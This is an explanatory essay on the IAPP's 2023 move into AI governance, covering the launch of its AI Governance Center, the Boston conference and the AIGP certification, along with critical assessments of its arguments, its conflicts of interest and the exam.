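# How the IAPP Entered AI Governance in 2023 and Founded the AI Governance Global Conference

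## The IAPP and the privacy profession before May 2023

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) is a not-for-profit membership body for people who handle data protection in companies, governments and other organisations. It began in 2000 and is based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Since September 2024, its name has been just the initials. On 10 May 2023 it expanded into artificial intelligence (AI) by launching an AI Governance Center and announcing a yearly conference, which first met in Boston that November as AI Governance Global. AI governance means the policies, roles, assessments and controls by which an organisation manages the risks of the AI it builds, buys or uses. The IAPP argued for the move largely by pointing to what had already happened in privacy.

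### Members, exams and conferences

Members pay dues and get newsletters, research, local chapter meetings and a network of people in similar jobs. The IAPP also trains and examines privacy staff. Before 2023 its main certifications were the Certified Information Privacy Professional, which covers privacy law and comes in versions for different jurisdictions; the Certified Information Privacy Manager, for running a privacy programme; and the Certified Information Privacy Technologist, for people in IT. Holders must keep earning continuing-education credits, which they can get from many of the IAPP's own articles and reports.

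The association calls itself policy neutral. Its chief executive, J. Trevor Hughes, told Computerworld that it does no lobbying and prefers to bring regulators, advocates, academics and industry into one forum. Under American tax law it is a business league, the category for trade and professional associations. Most of its money comes from things it sells. The IAPP's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 lists total revenue of $58.3 million, including $18.9 million from training and certification, $18.7 million from events, $12.9 million from membership dues, and $3.1 million from advertising and publications. The first two made up almost two-thirds of revenue, and a new AI certification and conference would extend both.

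### From 300 members to 80,000

The privacy profession hardly existed when the IAPP began. Agnes Bundy Scanlan, the first chair of its board, was working at Fleet Bank when her personnel director suggested that she apply to be the bank's privacy officer. She recalled to McGrail, in *17 years, 30,000 members, and no end in sight*, that she replied, "What's that?" She left a department of 200 people for a team of three, including herself. The IAPP then had about 100 members.

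It had 300 by December 2002, when it announced Hughes as its executive director. Hughes told the privacy-software company TrustArc, in *Meet J. Trevor Hughes, President & CEO, IAPP*, that he was born in Canada and trained as a lawyer in Maine. He said he had spent six years as in-house counsel at a large insurance company, where he faced privacy questions through some of the firm's first e-commerce projects, before becoming director of privacy at an internet start-up. He had also run the Network Advertising Initiative, an association of online advertising companies. Harriet Pearson, a board member at the time, said he stood out because he knew the privacy field and had experience running an association, according to Bryant in *Celebrating 20 years*.

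Membership grew steadily for the next 14 years and then very fast. By the IAPP's count, it was about 25,000 in January 2017, passed 30,000 that summer and reached about 45,000 towards the end of 2018. Business NH Magazine reported 75,000 members about 20 years into Hughes's tenure, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board to Prep Oversight Teams* (2023) reported 80,000 on the day the AI Governance Center opened.

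Hughes named the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a major reason for the growth in 2017 and 2018. The EU adopted the regulation in 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018. Article 37 requires an organisation to appoint a data protection officer if it is a public authority, or if its core activities involve large-scale, regular and systematic monitoring of people or large-scale processing of especially sensitive data, such as health or criminal records. The officer advises the organisation, monitors its compliance and deals with the regulator. The article also calls for "expert knowledge of data protection law and practices". It does not require a certificate, but employers who need to fill the post quickly need some evidence of that knowledge, and candidates need a way to acquire it.

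Sepideh Javaherian, the IAPP's 30,000th member, managed projects in Brussels for ETIS, a community of European telecom companies. She had no background in data protection, but her job had come to include it. According to McGrail, one of ETIS's members recommended the IAPP, and Javaherian joined and signed up for GDPR training to help her act as data protection officer.

The IAPP's revenue from its programmes (courses, exams, events, dues and publications) also rose, from $14.5 million in 2016 to $41.3 million in 2018, according to ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*, which compiles the association's tax filings. The privacy-technology industry grew too. The IAPP's first directory of vendors, in January 2017, listed 36 companies, and the fourth edition, in September 2018, listed 192.

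Hughes linked this growth to the GDPR, and the timing supports him, but it is hard to say how much of it the GDPR caused. Membership rose by another 35,000 between late 2018 and May 2023, long after the first rush to fill the new posts, and in those years Hughes also pointed to new laws elsewhere and to growth during the pandemic. He expected further legislation to have a similar effect, telling Business NH Magazine that an American federal privacy law would be "a massive catalyst for growth and change". He also projected that the world would need 1.5 to 2.5 million privacy professionals within five to ten years.

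The IAPP later took the GDPR years as its model for AI, expecting new rules to create demand for people who understood them and a professional body to train and certify those people. The GDPR had required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer by a set date, but in the spring of 2023 the EU's AI Act was still a draft and imposed no such requirement.

### What a privacy team can and cannot reuse

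Loan scoring is a good test of how far privacy work prepares people for AI governance. Suppose a lender uses software to score applications, and its privacy team has already assessed the system. The team has listed the data the software uses (income, repayment history, postcode), where each item comes from, why the lender needs it and how long the lender keeps it. It has checked the legal basis, the security and the contract with the credit bureau. It has also recorded the risks to applicants, the measures that reduce them and the name of the manager who accepts the remaining risk. This is an impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before high-risk processing such as automated scoring that decides whether someone gets credit.

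The lender now wants to govern the system as AI, and adds three checks. The first is for discrimination. If the software approves 60 of every 100 men who apply and 42 of every 100 women, the women's approval rate is 70% of the men's. That gap alone does not prove unfair treatment, because the applicants may differ in income or debt. An analyst has to find out whether those differences explain the gap, or whether some input, such as an interrupted work history, is acting as a proxy for sex. The analyst also has to check whether another version of the model would predict repayment about as well with a smaller gap. The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot tell directly from its records how many refusals were mistakes.

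Very little of a privacy officer's training covers this, and some of the training conflicts with it. Testing for a gap between men and women requires a record of each person's sex, but under the privacy principle of data minimisation, the lender should collect no more than it needs.

The second check, explainability, is split more evenly between privacy teams and data scientists. Privacy teams know how to write a notice that an applicant can understand. A data scientist is needed to work out which factors led a complex model to refuse a particular applicant, and whether the reasons in the letter are the real ones.

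Human review is the privacy practice that carries over best to AI governance. The GDPR already gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions, so the privacy team probably has a request channel, deadlines and a log. It still has to add a test of whether the review is meaningful. A review does little for an applicant if the reviewer sees only the score or almost never overturns it.

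So the lender can keep most of its procedure: the inventory, the written assessment, the sign-off and the route for complaints. But it needs new skills in statistics and model testing. Hughes made a similar distinction in Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on 'upskilling' for AI governance* (2023). He said privacy staff had "massively transferable skills" but had not traditionally worked on algorithmic bias, fairness, testing for discriminatory outcomes, content moderation or intellectual property. Bloomberg Law also named impact assessments as an area of overlap and used discrimination in lending as its example. A bank may already employ people with the missing skills in the departments that validate its credit models or check compliance with fair-lending law, in which case it is not obvious that the privacy office should lead.

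### The IAPP-FTI report of January 2023

The IAPP had some evidence that organisations were using privacy as the starting point for AI governance. In January 2023 it published the *Privacy and AI Governance Report* with FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm. Katharina Koerner, the IAPP's principal researcher for technology, wrote the report with Jake Frazier, who led FTI's information governance, privacy and security practice.

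The research drew on interviews with people in technology, life sciences, telecommunications, banking, staffing and retail organisations in North America, Europe and Asia. Each interview covered governance, risk, processes, tools and skills. The research also drew on workshops and live survey sessions with 120 people at the IAPP's leadership retreat in July 2022, including chief privacy officers, lawyers, product managers, data scientists and AI engineers.

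The main result was that more than half of organisations were building responsible-AI governance on top of existing, mature privacy programmes. 60% of respondents said their organisations had published guidelines for the ethical use of AI, internally or externally. But according to CPO Magazine's *IAPP Report*, 80% said that high-level declarations had not yet turned into clear requirements for developers, and only 30% had a formal process for deciding when an AI system needs an assessment. The share with a central inventory of their models was also 30%. About 40% of those already working on responsible-AI governance were building assessments of algorithms on top of their privacy processes. Respondents ranked harmful bias as the top risk, ahead of bad governance and unclear law. Koerner and Frazier found that organisations were struggling to obtain tools that detect bias consistently.

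Sources differ on which group the central figure describes. The IAPP's page for the report gave it as more than 50% of organisations. In its launch announcement in May, the IAPP (2023) gave it as over 50% of "respondents designing AI governance approaches", a smaller group. Tech Brew reported it as 50% of that group. Hughes told the same outlet that privacy leaders were already being given responsibility for AI governance in over half of cases. That is a different claim, since a company can use the privacy team's forms and still leave a risk or data-science chief in charge.

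The narrower version is safer to use, because the share could be over or under half depending on who is counted. CPO Magazine reported that 10% of respondents had no plans for AI governance. If 51% of the other 90% were building on privacy programmes, that would be about 46% of the whole sample.

The results are also imprecise. The IAPP's account of the method does not give the number of interviews or separate their results from those of the retreat. Even if all 120 people at the retreat had answered and had been a random sample, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. But the retreat was for leaders of the privacy profession, so companies that had assigned AI to engineers or a risk department were less likely to have someone there. Both publishers also had a commercial interest in the subject, the IAPP through training and FTI through consulting.

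The report shows that by the middle of 2022 a fair number of privacy leaders were already reusing their programmes for AI, and that they lacked tools and skills for part of the job. It cannot show what share of all organisations worked this way, or whether starting from privacy gives better results. Koerner and Frazier found that organisations with clearly explained governance models described close collaboration with their privacy teams, but these organisations may simply have been better run.

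### The Global Privacy Summit of April 2023

The retreat took place four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a later survey of its members, the IAPP found that AI governance rose from an average rank of ninth among privacy teams' strategic priorities in 2022 to second in 2023.

The change was visible at the Global Privacy Summit, the IAPP's big annual conference, in Washington in early April 2023. Katz wrote in *Reporting from the IAPP Global Privacy Summit* that generative AI, which produces text or images, was "taking center stage". From the main stage, keynote speaker Nina Schick told privacy officers that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days and more than 100 million in two months.

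Regulators had just given the audience a more pressing reason to care. The week before, Italy's data protection authority had blocked ChatGPT in the country, and Canada's privacy commissioner announced an investigation of OpenAI only hours before a panel on how to govern AI. According to LaCasse's *What's next for potential global AI regulation, best practices*, the Italian authority objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages and had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its model. Both are ordinary data protection questions, so privacy officers whose colleagues had started using ChatGPT already had a problem to handle in their existing jobs.

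AI was only part of the programme. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2023), a think tank whose experts spoke on 11 panels, described a standing-room-only session on AI with a deputy general counsel of OpenAI and an equally full one on American privacy law. Other panels covered children's privacy and contracts for sending data abroad.

The sessions on AI went well beyond personal data. In his keynote, Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that AI was unregulated, saying that existing law against discrimination in lending, housing and employment applied to it and that there was "no AI carveout". For a lender like the one above, that meant it already had a duty to check its model for discrimination, even without an AI law. Koerner ran an all-day workshop on AI governance. LaCasse also reported that Rocco Panetta, the IAPP's country leader for Italy, had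 proposed that companies using AI go back to combining the roles of data protection officer and chief ethics officer. Five weeks later the IAPP began to offer privacy staff a version of that wider role.

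## The May 2023 launch and the decision to hold a conference

The IAPP announced its move into AI on 10 May 2023 with a press release and a letter to members. In the press release, it promised a weekly newsletter, a new training course and certification, and an annual conference starting in Boston that November. The IAPP's AI Governance Center would provide all of these, advised by a board of outside experts.

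The letter was aimed more at privacy staff. J. Trevor Hughes and Mikko Niva signed the emailed version, the IAPP's *AI Governance Center, a call to action for the privacy profession* (2023). Niva chaired the IAPP's board of directors and was Vodafone's global privacy officer. Hughes and Niva told members that many of them were "already doing the work" of governing AI, and asked them to warn their teams that they needed broader skills. They also reported that the board had unanimously approved creating the centre.

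The next day, Hughes took questions about the launch in a live online session with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and one of the new advisers (Hughes, 2023, *The IAPP AI Governance Center*).

### Why a separate conference?

In their letter, Hughes and Niva reported the directors' vote on the centre, which they said the IAPP would use to provide resources, networking, training and certification. They did not mention a conference. The directors may have approved the conference as part of the same plan or left that decision to Hughes and his staff. The letter also leaves out the date of the vote, the cost and any alternatives the directors considered.

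There seems to be no published account of who proposed a separate conference or why the IAPP thought its Global Privacy Summit was not enough. A session on AI at the summit had already drawn a standing-room-only crowd five weeks earlier.

The closest thing to a stated reason for holding a conference is in the event's advertising. The notice in The Boston Calendar, a local listings site, included a question about who was "minding the store" while everyone spent billions on AI. It described the IAPP as "ideally positioned" to explain AI governance after 23 years of work on privacy. The same pitch could also have advertised extra AI sessions at the summit, so it doesn't explain why the IAPP held a separate conference.

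Later in May, Hughes came closer to arguing for a conference in an interview for InformationWeek's *Can Privacy Professionals Bring Governance to AI Before Regulators?* No country had a comprehensive AI law, he said, so companies would have to assess the risks themselves and "share information with each other to identify and benchmark best practices". Hughes was talking about industry in general and did not give this as the reason for the Boston event, though a conference is an obvious place to share such information.

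The IAPP probably had practical reasons for holding a separate conference. An engineer or a bank's model-risk manager has little reason to attend a privacy summit but might come to an event with AI in its name. The next summit was also almost a year away, a long time in the months after ChatGPT's release. A conference could also make money, since events had brought in almost a third of the IAPP's revenue in 2022. Hughes told InformationWeek that the training and certification would be ready around the end of September, so a November conference would bring likely buyers together a few weeks later.

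Adding an event was also fairly routine for the association. By 7 June it had settled on the name AI Governance Global and was inviting proposals from speakers in its weekly email (IAPP, 2023). The same email promoted data protection conferences in Munich, Rotterdam and the UK, a privacy forum in Singapore, and the 2024 summit, so the IAPP meant the new conference to run alongside the summit from the start. But the schedule was tight. Speakers had to apply by 11 June, a month after the launch, and the conference was less than six months after the launch.

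### The 17 advisers

The IAPP named 17 people to the centre's advisory board. (The press release has 18 entries, but the lawyer Eduardo Ustaran appears twice.) Privacy officers from companies were the largest group:

| Type of member | Number | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Company privacy officers | 5 | Microsoft, Google, IBM, eBay, Fanatics |
| Law firm partners | 3 | Hogan Lovells, Mayer Brown, BNH.AI |
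| Academics | 3 | Oxford, Brown, Ohio State |
| Government officials | 2 | US National Institute of Standards and Technology; Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority |
| Company compliance officer | 1 | ZoomInfo |
| Others | 3 | Responsible AI Institute; Simply Privacy, a consultancy; one technology policy expert with no employer listed |

Hughes told Tech Brew that the advisers would comment on the training and certifications and put the IAPP "in touch with the people that we need to be talking to". That describes an advisory role, with the decisions left to the IAPP. In the IAPP's current description, *AI Governance Center Advisory Board*, members similarly give "insight and advice", and there is an annual call for volunteers.

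The board also helped get the launch noticed. Bloomberg Law and Tech Brew both mentioned the technology companies in their headlines but not the IAPP. The board's membership was somewhat awkward, since Microsoft, Google and IBM all sell AI, and their executives would now advise on what the people who check AI should learn. None of the six company members had a job title in engineering or data science, although those departments would have to do much of the testing.

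### Hughes's argument for training privacy staff

Hughes made much the same case in each of his interviews that May. Put as premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. Organisations have plenty of AI principles, but principles achieve nothing unless somebody inside the organisation applies them.
2. Nobody is training people to do that job.
3. Privacy professionals already have much of the experience it requires.
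4. They lack some of the skills, especially on bias and fairness, but they can learn them.
5. So the IAPP should train and certify privacy professionals in AI governance, and should do it quickly.

Organizations needed staff to apply AI principles. Hughes told Bloomberg Law that there were "lots of AI frameworks and principles" but fewer "tools and structures inside organizations" to put them into practice. The IAPP-FTI survey had found the same gap between declarations and requirements. A lender can publish a promise to treat applicants fairly, but it still needs staff to decide how large a difference in approval rates calls for an investigation, and who can stop the system from going live.

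The evidence is weaker for Hughes's claim that nobody was training these people. He acknowledged that universities, think tanks and advocacy groups were working on AI, but told InformationWeek that any organisation "building the people to actually do the work" was "completely missing". When the IAPP surveyed its members that spring, it reported that 33% cited a lack of professional training and certification as a key challenge, and 31% cited a lack of qualified people. These figures show a real shortage, but one would expect them to be higher if no training had existed. Some respondents, though, may have been too early in their AI work to notice what was missing.

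In the press release, Hughes said privacy professionals had skills that transfer to AI governance, such as dealing with risks that are still taking shape, understanding new technologies and applying rules from many jurisdictions. Montgomery called them "ideally suited" to the work. Hughes, Montgomery and Niva all had careers in privacy, so this view was unsurprising.

Even if they were right, privacy staff are not necessarily the best people to train. The lender could teach its privacy officer to test for discrimination, or teach the analyst who already validates its credit models to run an impact assessment. Hughes did not compare the two. Training the analyst might well be easier in a bank, while training the privacy officer is probably easier in a retailer that has a privacy office but no model validators.

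The IAPP's approach has the advantage of speed. "We need people almost immediately, like we need them now," Hughes told InformationWeek. The association already had 80,000 members, an examination system and local chapters in many countries. If companies needed thousands of people within a year or two, retraining an organised profession was probably quicker than assembling a new one from scattered specialists.

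Niva said that the speed of AI adoption gave "a sense of urgency that I'm not sure we've seen before". But companies had no legal deadline like the GDPR's, and Hughes did not expect the EU to finish its AI Act before the autumn. The IAPP was betting that employers would hire and train people anyway, or that deadlines would come soon enough.

### Was AI already the privacy leader's job?

Hughes also suggested to Tech Brew that employers had largely made the choice already, since the privacy leader was being given responsibility for AI governance in over half of cases. However, the IAPP-FTI survey behind that claim had counted respondents who were building AI governance on privacy programmes, regardless of who was in charge.

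Better evidence came out in December, when the IAPP published more results from its spring survey of members. The survey found that 57% of privacy functions had taken on additional responsibility for AI governance. This is close to what Hughes had said and suggests he was right about the general trend.

The survey still does not show that privacy leaders were in charge. A team can take on additional responsibility by reviewing one section of an assessment that the risk department owns. The survey also went to IAPP members, so it would tend to miss organisations where nobody in privacy worked on AI. 60% of respondents' organisations had set up a dedicated AI governance function or would probably do so within a year. Some of those functions may have been inside the privacy office, but an organisation might also create one because it wants the work done elsewhere. We can be fairly confident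 only that most privacy teams in the IAPP's membership had some part in AI governance by mid-2023, and we don't know how many led it.

### Omer Tene's objection

Two weeks after the launch, nearly 1,000 Canadian privacy professionals met in Toronto for the IAPP's national symposium. *Notes from the IAPP Canada Managing Director, 26 May 2023* (Klein, 2023) lists the role of privacy staff in governing AI among the issues they debated.

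One of the doubters was Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin Procter. He was formerly the IAPP's vice president and chief knowledge officer and is now a senior fellow there, according to its *Omer Tene* profile page. In a 2025 column for the IAPP, Kris Klein, its country leader for Canada, recalled that Tene had suggested on LinkedIn "a few years ago" that AI and privacy should perhaps not mingle as much as Hughes and others wanted. Klein thought that Tene, a good friend of Hughes, was at least partly playing devil's advocate.

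Tene's own words read as more serious than that. In an essay quoted in *Is AI Policy a Privacy Issue?*, TeachPrivacy's announcement of a debate with him, he wrote that AI raises many policy issues, "most of which have little to do with privacy". He added that people whose only tool is a hammer treat everything as a nail. He advised privacy policymakers "to not jump ahead of the pack" because they had more to learn. He also asked whether an AI governance programme should "be overseen by an overwhelmingly privacy board".

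It is not clear which board he meant. The IAPP's directors had approved the centre, and the 17 advisers had no power to oversee anything. If he meant the advisers, nine of the 17 had privacy or data protection in their job title, department or firm's name, which is a majority but not an overwhelming one. That count is a minimum because it leaves out people like Ustaran, whom the IAPP had recently featured in a discussion of Meta's data transfers.

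The two remarks about policymakers and the board survive because Eric Goldman, a law professor, added them to *Privacy Law Is Devouring Internet Law (and Other Doctrines)…To Everyone’s Detriment*, a blog post he had published the day before the launch. Writing about privacy law in general, he argued that the field has no natural boundary and keeps growing because almost any policy question has some effect on privacy. Privacy experts then make decisions on subjects they do not know well, he argued, and give privacy too much weight against everything else. His main example was California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a law presented as protecting children's privacy that, in his view, censors a great deal of online speech.

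Most of Goldman's argument is about legislators and regulators, while Hughes was talking about staff inside companies. But Goldman also objected to making privacy professionals the gatekeepers for new products, because "there's always some privacy reason to object". That objection applies directly to a company that gives its privacy office the final say over AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2024) quoted Goldman and disagreed with him. Solove accepted that existing privacy law falls far short, but argued that a better version would do much to solve AI's privacy problems. He wrote that many of them are variations on old ones, such as collecting people's data without consent or drawing inferences they did not expect. This is a good reason to keep privacy experts involved, but it does little to address Tene's concern about AI problems that have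 nothing to do with privacy.

Hughes and Tene agreed about a good deal. Hughes accepted that much of what privacy staff still had to learn lay outside privacy, and he concluded that they should start learning, with the IAPP as their teacher. Tene thought they should learn more before they took the lead, and he doubted that a privacy body should supervise the programme. Tene has since moved into AI law himself. He told a DataGrail panel that he used to be a privacy lawyer and had been an AI lawyer too for almost three years. His move does not contradict his earlier view, because he had only asked people to learn first.

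The IAPP answered the objection partly by making the centre's audience wider than its membership. In the launch letter, it promised help to "emerging AI governance professionals" as well as privacy staff, and it later wrote that AI governance needed professionalising "as its own domain". Klein answered the objection in 2025 by saying there was "now no doubt" that the two fields had intertwined. He is probably right about the jobs. But the IAPP had spent two years encouraging people to combine them, and we can't tell from employers doing so whether their AI systems are better governed as a result.

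An opinion piece that the IAPP published later gives a more useful answer. It recommends dividing a large AI governance assignment into what privacy staff can already do, what they need to learn, what belongs to another department and what the organisation should buy in. At the lender, the privacy officer would run the assessment and learn enough statistics to question the results, while the analysts would do the testing.

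That deals with most of the expertise problem, but someone still has to decide what to do when privacy and fairness conflict. For example, testing for discrimination can mean recording each applicant's sex. Goldman predicts that privacy officers will refuse too often.

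## Building the programme and appointing Ashley Casovan, June to October 2023

Hughes had concluded that privacy staff should start learning AI governance, so the IAPP had to decide what they should learn. In June 2023 it published a body of knowledge, a list of what an exam will test, for a new certification called the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). Because the occupation was so new, the list was also close to a job description.

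### The body of knowledge

The June version had six main parts, built around what a practitioner does to guide an organisation's use of AI. Cornelia Kutterer, a research fellow at Université Grenoble Alpes and an adviser to the centre, said it covered the basics of machine learning, what is unique about AI, research on AI safety, and the duties in the EU's AI Act and other rules. The training course that followed also covered the AI development life cycle, the stages from planning a system to using it daily.

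A privacy officer at the lender would need all of this to question the loan-scoring system. The basics of machine learning explain how a model trained on old lending decisions can repeat the bias in them. The law determines which refusals the lender must explain and which differences in treatment are illegal. Knowing the system's life cycle helps the officer decide when to test for discrimination, because a test is much more useful before the system goes live than a year afterwards.

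The standard is fairly modest. Doug Forman, the IAPP's certification director, said he expected people to have "a degree of familiarity" with everything on the list. Someone familiar with bias testing can ask for approval rates by sex, but would probably still need an analyst to interpret them.

Forman said the IAPP had built the document much faster than usual because so many members and outsiders volunteered. His team consulted people in privacy, law, ethics, academia and computer science, and IBM staff commented on drafts. He expected the document to change with the field and said the IAPP would review it every six months.

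By early 2025 the document had seven domains, which the IAPP condensed to four from 3 February, according to its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. The four are the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, governing AI development, and governing AI deployment and use. The split between development and deployment is useful for a lender, which may well buy its scoring system from someone else.

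### The course and the exam

The IAPP built the training course in 17 weeks, although its courses typically take a year. Marla Berry, the training director, said her team saved time by inviting experts to the IAPP's headquarters to record video lessons. Brenda Leong, a partner at the law firm BNH.AI and a member of the advisory board, reviewed the lessons as executive editor. The IAPP decided against a printed textbook for the time being because the field was changing too quickly.

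The course launched on 2 October, close to the date Hughes had given in May. The exam took another six months, so the IAPP could sell the course at the Boston conference in November but could not yet offer a certificate.

Two hundred people sat the first exam on 4 April 2024 at the Global Privacy Summit in Washington (Swift, 2024, *IAPP's new AI thought leader says human element needed for system governance*). A month earlier, the IAPP (2024) had set the price at $649 for members and $799 for everyone else, and said that over 4,000 people had signed up for the training. The IAPP's *AIGP candidate handbook* (2024) required no earlier qualification, but candidates had to be members or pay a maintenance fee to receive the certificate. Since 2025 the exam has had 100 questions and a three-hour limit. The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study.

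The IAPP later sold its 10,000th AIGP training, according to *AI governance professionals* by Casovan, Brown and Ibeji. Some buyers may never have taken or passed the exam. The IAPP also reports awarding 100,000 certifications, but that total covers all its exams, so it's unclear how many people hold the AIGP.

### The 45 supporters

When the course launched, the IAPP (2023), in *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals*, listed the centre's first "Foundational Supporters". They had promised to train more than 1,000 employees between them, or about 22 each on average. For companies the size of Microsoft, Pfizer or Walgreens, this was a small commitment. The IAPP described the group as ranging from Fortune 500 companies to "global government agencies", but none of the 45 is a government agency. (The closest is Air New Zealand, an airline in which the state owns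 a majority.)

Seven of the supporters are law firms, and at least six more are consultancies or accounting firms, which could expect clients to ask them about AI. FICO, whose credit scores many American lenders use, also signed up. So did Microsoft, Google, IBM and ZoomInfo, all of which had people on the advisory board, and Vodafone, where Niva worked. The list shows that some large companies took the idea seriously enough to be named as supporters, though several already had close ties to the IAPP.

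### Hughes's October essay

In the same week, Hughes opened Privacy. Security. Risk. (P.S.R.), the IAPP's autumn conference, in San Diego with a story about car brakes. He said that brakes had not made cars slower, and that nobody could have built fast cars without them (Zweifel-Keegan, 2023, *Notes from the IAPP Managing Director, Washington DC, 6 Oct. 2023*). Hughes argued the point at more length in an essay the IAPP published that week, *The time to professionalize AI governance is now*.

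Hughes wrote that nothing had prepared the IAPP for the growth in demand once the GDPR required organisations to designate qualified people, and that there were still too few of them years later. He thought earlier training would have reduced the shortage, and that AI was heading for the same problem. Waiting for new laws, he argued, would "inexcusably delay" protections that people already needed.

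He listed four things that a profession needs:

1. Specialist knowledge, which associations, governments and international bodies keep up to date.
2. Credentials that show what a practitioner knows, preferably with international recognition.
3. Regulatory recognition, such as a rule that organisations must put a qualified person in charge.
4. Norms and ethics, like the codes of conduct in law and medicine.

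The IAPP could supply the first two itself and had just started selling a course, but only governments could supply the third. The fourth is hard to achieve with a voluntary certificate. A doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose the right to practise, but someone who loses their AIGP can carry on in the same job because the job doesn't require it.

The essay also focused less on privacy than Hughes's interviews in May had. He listed privacy with cybersecurity, data governance, risk management, compliance and organisational ethics as fields whose staff could retrain, and he called retraining only a partial solution. This moved him a little closer to Tene's position. It also left open whether the lender should train its privacy officer or the analyst who validates its credit models.

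### How large was the shortage?

Hughes predicted in the essay that organisations would soon need "hundreds of thousands" of AI governance professionals. When the course went on sale, he put the need at "tens of thousands". He didn't show a calculation for either figure, and the IAPP's progress would look very different depending on which was used. For example, 10,000 course sales would equal 20% of a need for 50,000 people, but 2% of a need for 500,000.

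Hughes had better evidence in the announcement of the supporters. He repeated the IAPP's figure that 60% of organisations had an AI governance function or would probably soon set one up, and added that only 20% had a designated AI governance professional. He called the difference a workforce gap.

But the two figures describe different points in time. The 60% includes organisations that had not yet set up any AI governance, and we would not expect them to have staff for it. Others may have given the work to a committee. The survey is decent evidence that many organisations were planning to govern AI, but it doesn't show how many had tried and failed to hire someone.

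### Does the GDPR precedent hold?

Hughes said that demand for privacy staff rose sharply because of a legal requirement. None of the three AI measures he cited required companies to appoint an equivalent of the data protection officer.

Executive Order 13960 directed American federal agencies to name officials responsible for AI and to train staff, but it did not apply to companies. A proposed Canadian code for generative AI also provided for designating responsible staff, but it was voluntary.

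The drafts of the EU's AI Act came closest. They would have required people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. But the duty would have applied to particular systems, so a lender could have met it by training the loan officers who review the scores, without creating an AI governance post or hiring anyone with a certificate. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has a similar rule and adds a general duty on AI literacy among staff, but it still has no equivalent of the data protection officer.

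The AIGP itself has received little official recognition. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists the course in a training catalogue as *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) Training*, but the listing doesn't require anyone to take it.

Hughes could still be right about demand. Companies employ tax accountants, though no law requires them to, because tax law is complicated and mistakes are expensive. If AI rules are complicated enough, companies will want specialists for the same reason. So the GDPR years are reasonable evidence that new AI rules would create work, but much weaker evidence that demand would jump by a set date or that the work would go to a separate profession.

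Hughes also assumed that the privacy profession has been good for privacy. Ari Waldman, a law professor, attacked companies' internal privacy programmes in his book *Industry Unbound*. TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* calls the book an "eviscerating critique", although the interviewer thinks many such programmes are generally a good thing. Hughes offered no evidence that organisations with more trained privacy staff treat people's data better. Such evidence would have helped his case more than the growth in jobs did, since AI governance staff are meant to make AI systems safer.

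### The conflict of interest

The IAPP was arguing for a profession to which it would sell courses, exams and conference tickets. Training, certification and events had brought in almost two-thirds of its revenue in 2022. A shortage of AI governance professionals was good for its business, and a law requiring organisations to appoint them would help it more.

The association's revenue has grown steadily since then, with no obvious jump from AI. Revenue from its programmes rose from $53.6 million in 2022 to $59.3 million in 2023 and $63.7 million in 2024, according to ProPublica. It had risen by more than that in 2022 alone, before the IAPP sold any AI certification. These totals combine AI with privacy, so AI's share is unknown. As a rough guide, if 10,000 people each took the exam once at the members' price, the IAPP would receive about $6.5 million, probably over several years, plus whatever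 they paid for the course.

Hughes's pay rose faster, from about $746,000 in 2022 to $1.17 million in 2024. The rise may have been unrelated to AI. The IAPP reported in its tax return for 2022 that independent people reviewed and approved the chief executive's pay, using data on comparable jobs.

The same return reports a written conflict-of-interest policy, yearly disclosures by directors and senior staff, and a board on which 17 of the 18 voting members were independent. These are sensible safeguards against individuals profiting from the IAPP's decisions, but they do little about the association's own interest in finding a shortage.

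Some of the supporters also had products to sell. Credo AI and Enzai make AI governance software, and Transcend makes privacy software, so a larger profession would give them more potential customers. According to ProMarket's *When we outsource privacy compliance we may undermine privacy protection*, unclear GDPR rules and the fear of huge penalties may make privacy professionals "uniquely susceptible" to vendors who promise to make their troubles disappear.

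Vendors' support is not a bad sign in itself, because a good course could make staff better at seeing through such promises. It would be more worrying if vendors shaped the syllabus to suit their products. IBM, which sells AI, commented on the drafts, and its privacy chief, Montgomery, had joined the IAPP's board of directors by 2024. There is no sign that IBM's comments favoured its products, but the IAPP has not published the comments.

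Published criticism has mostly been about the exam. Gallaher, a cybersecurity executive with two of the IAPP's privacy certificates, failed it twice. In *Why I Failed the AIGP Exam*, she complained that it rewards "utopian" answers. Her example, from her preparation, is a system that shows bias against a group during testing but stays within the limits the project had set. The "correct" answer was to form a committee to reassess the model before going ahead. Gallaher thought a real business would launch the system and investigate at the same time, as long as it had mitigated the harm to individuals.

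Suppose the lender had decided in advance that women's approval rate must be at least 65% of men's. Its actual figure of 70% would pass, so Gallaher's approach would allow a launch. The exam's answer seems better here, because the limit may have been badly chosen and the harm to someone wrongly refused a mortgage is hard to mitigate. For a system that recommends films, Gallaher's answer would be the sensible one.

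Gallaher also objected that the IAPP does not tell candidates what they got wrong, gives them no meaningful appeal, and responded to her concerns by asking for more fees. The IAPP reuses exam questions, so it has a reason to keep the answers secret. That does not explain the lack of a meaningful appeal, which is awkward for a body that teaches human oversight. Gallaher has an interest of her own, though, because she co-chairs a local chapter of the FAIR Institute, which promotes a rival approach that expresses risks as probabilities and sums of money.

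The most detailed outside research is about privacy. Grover (2024), in *Unpacking Expertise in the Privacy Tech Industry*, drew on 29 interviews, 18 days at industry conferences and his own training and certification. He found that the industry divides expertise into technical, legal and operational parts, citing the IAPP's conferences, courses and certificates as an example. One senior developer felt unable to certify that a product complied with the law because it relied on other companies' systems, which were "completely opaque to us". A certified AI governance officer at a lender could have the same difficulty with a scoring model the lender had bought. Grover also argued that training and certification requirements help keep ordinary people out of decisions about their data.

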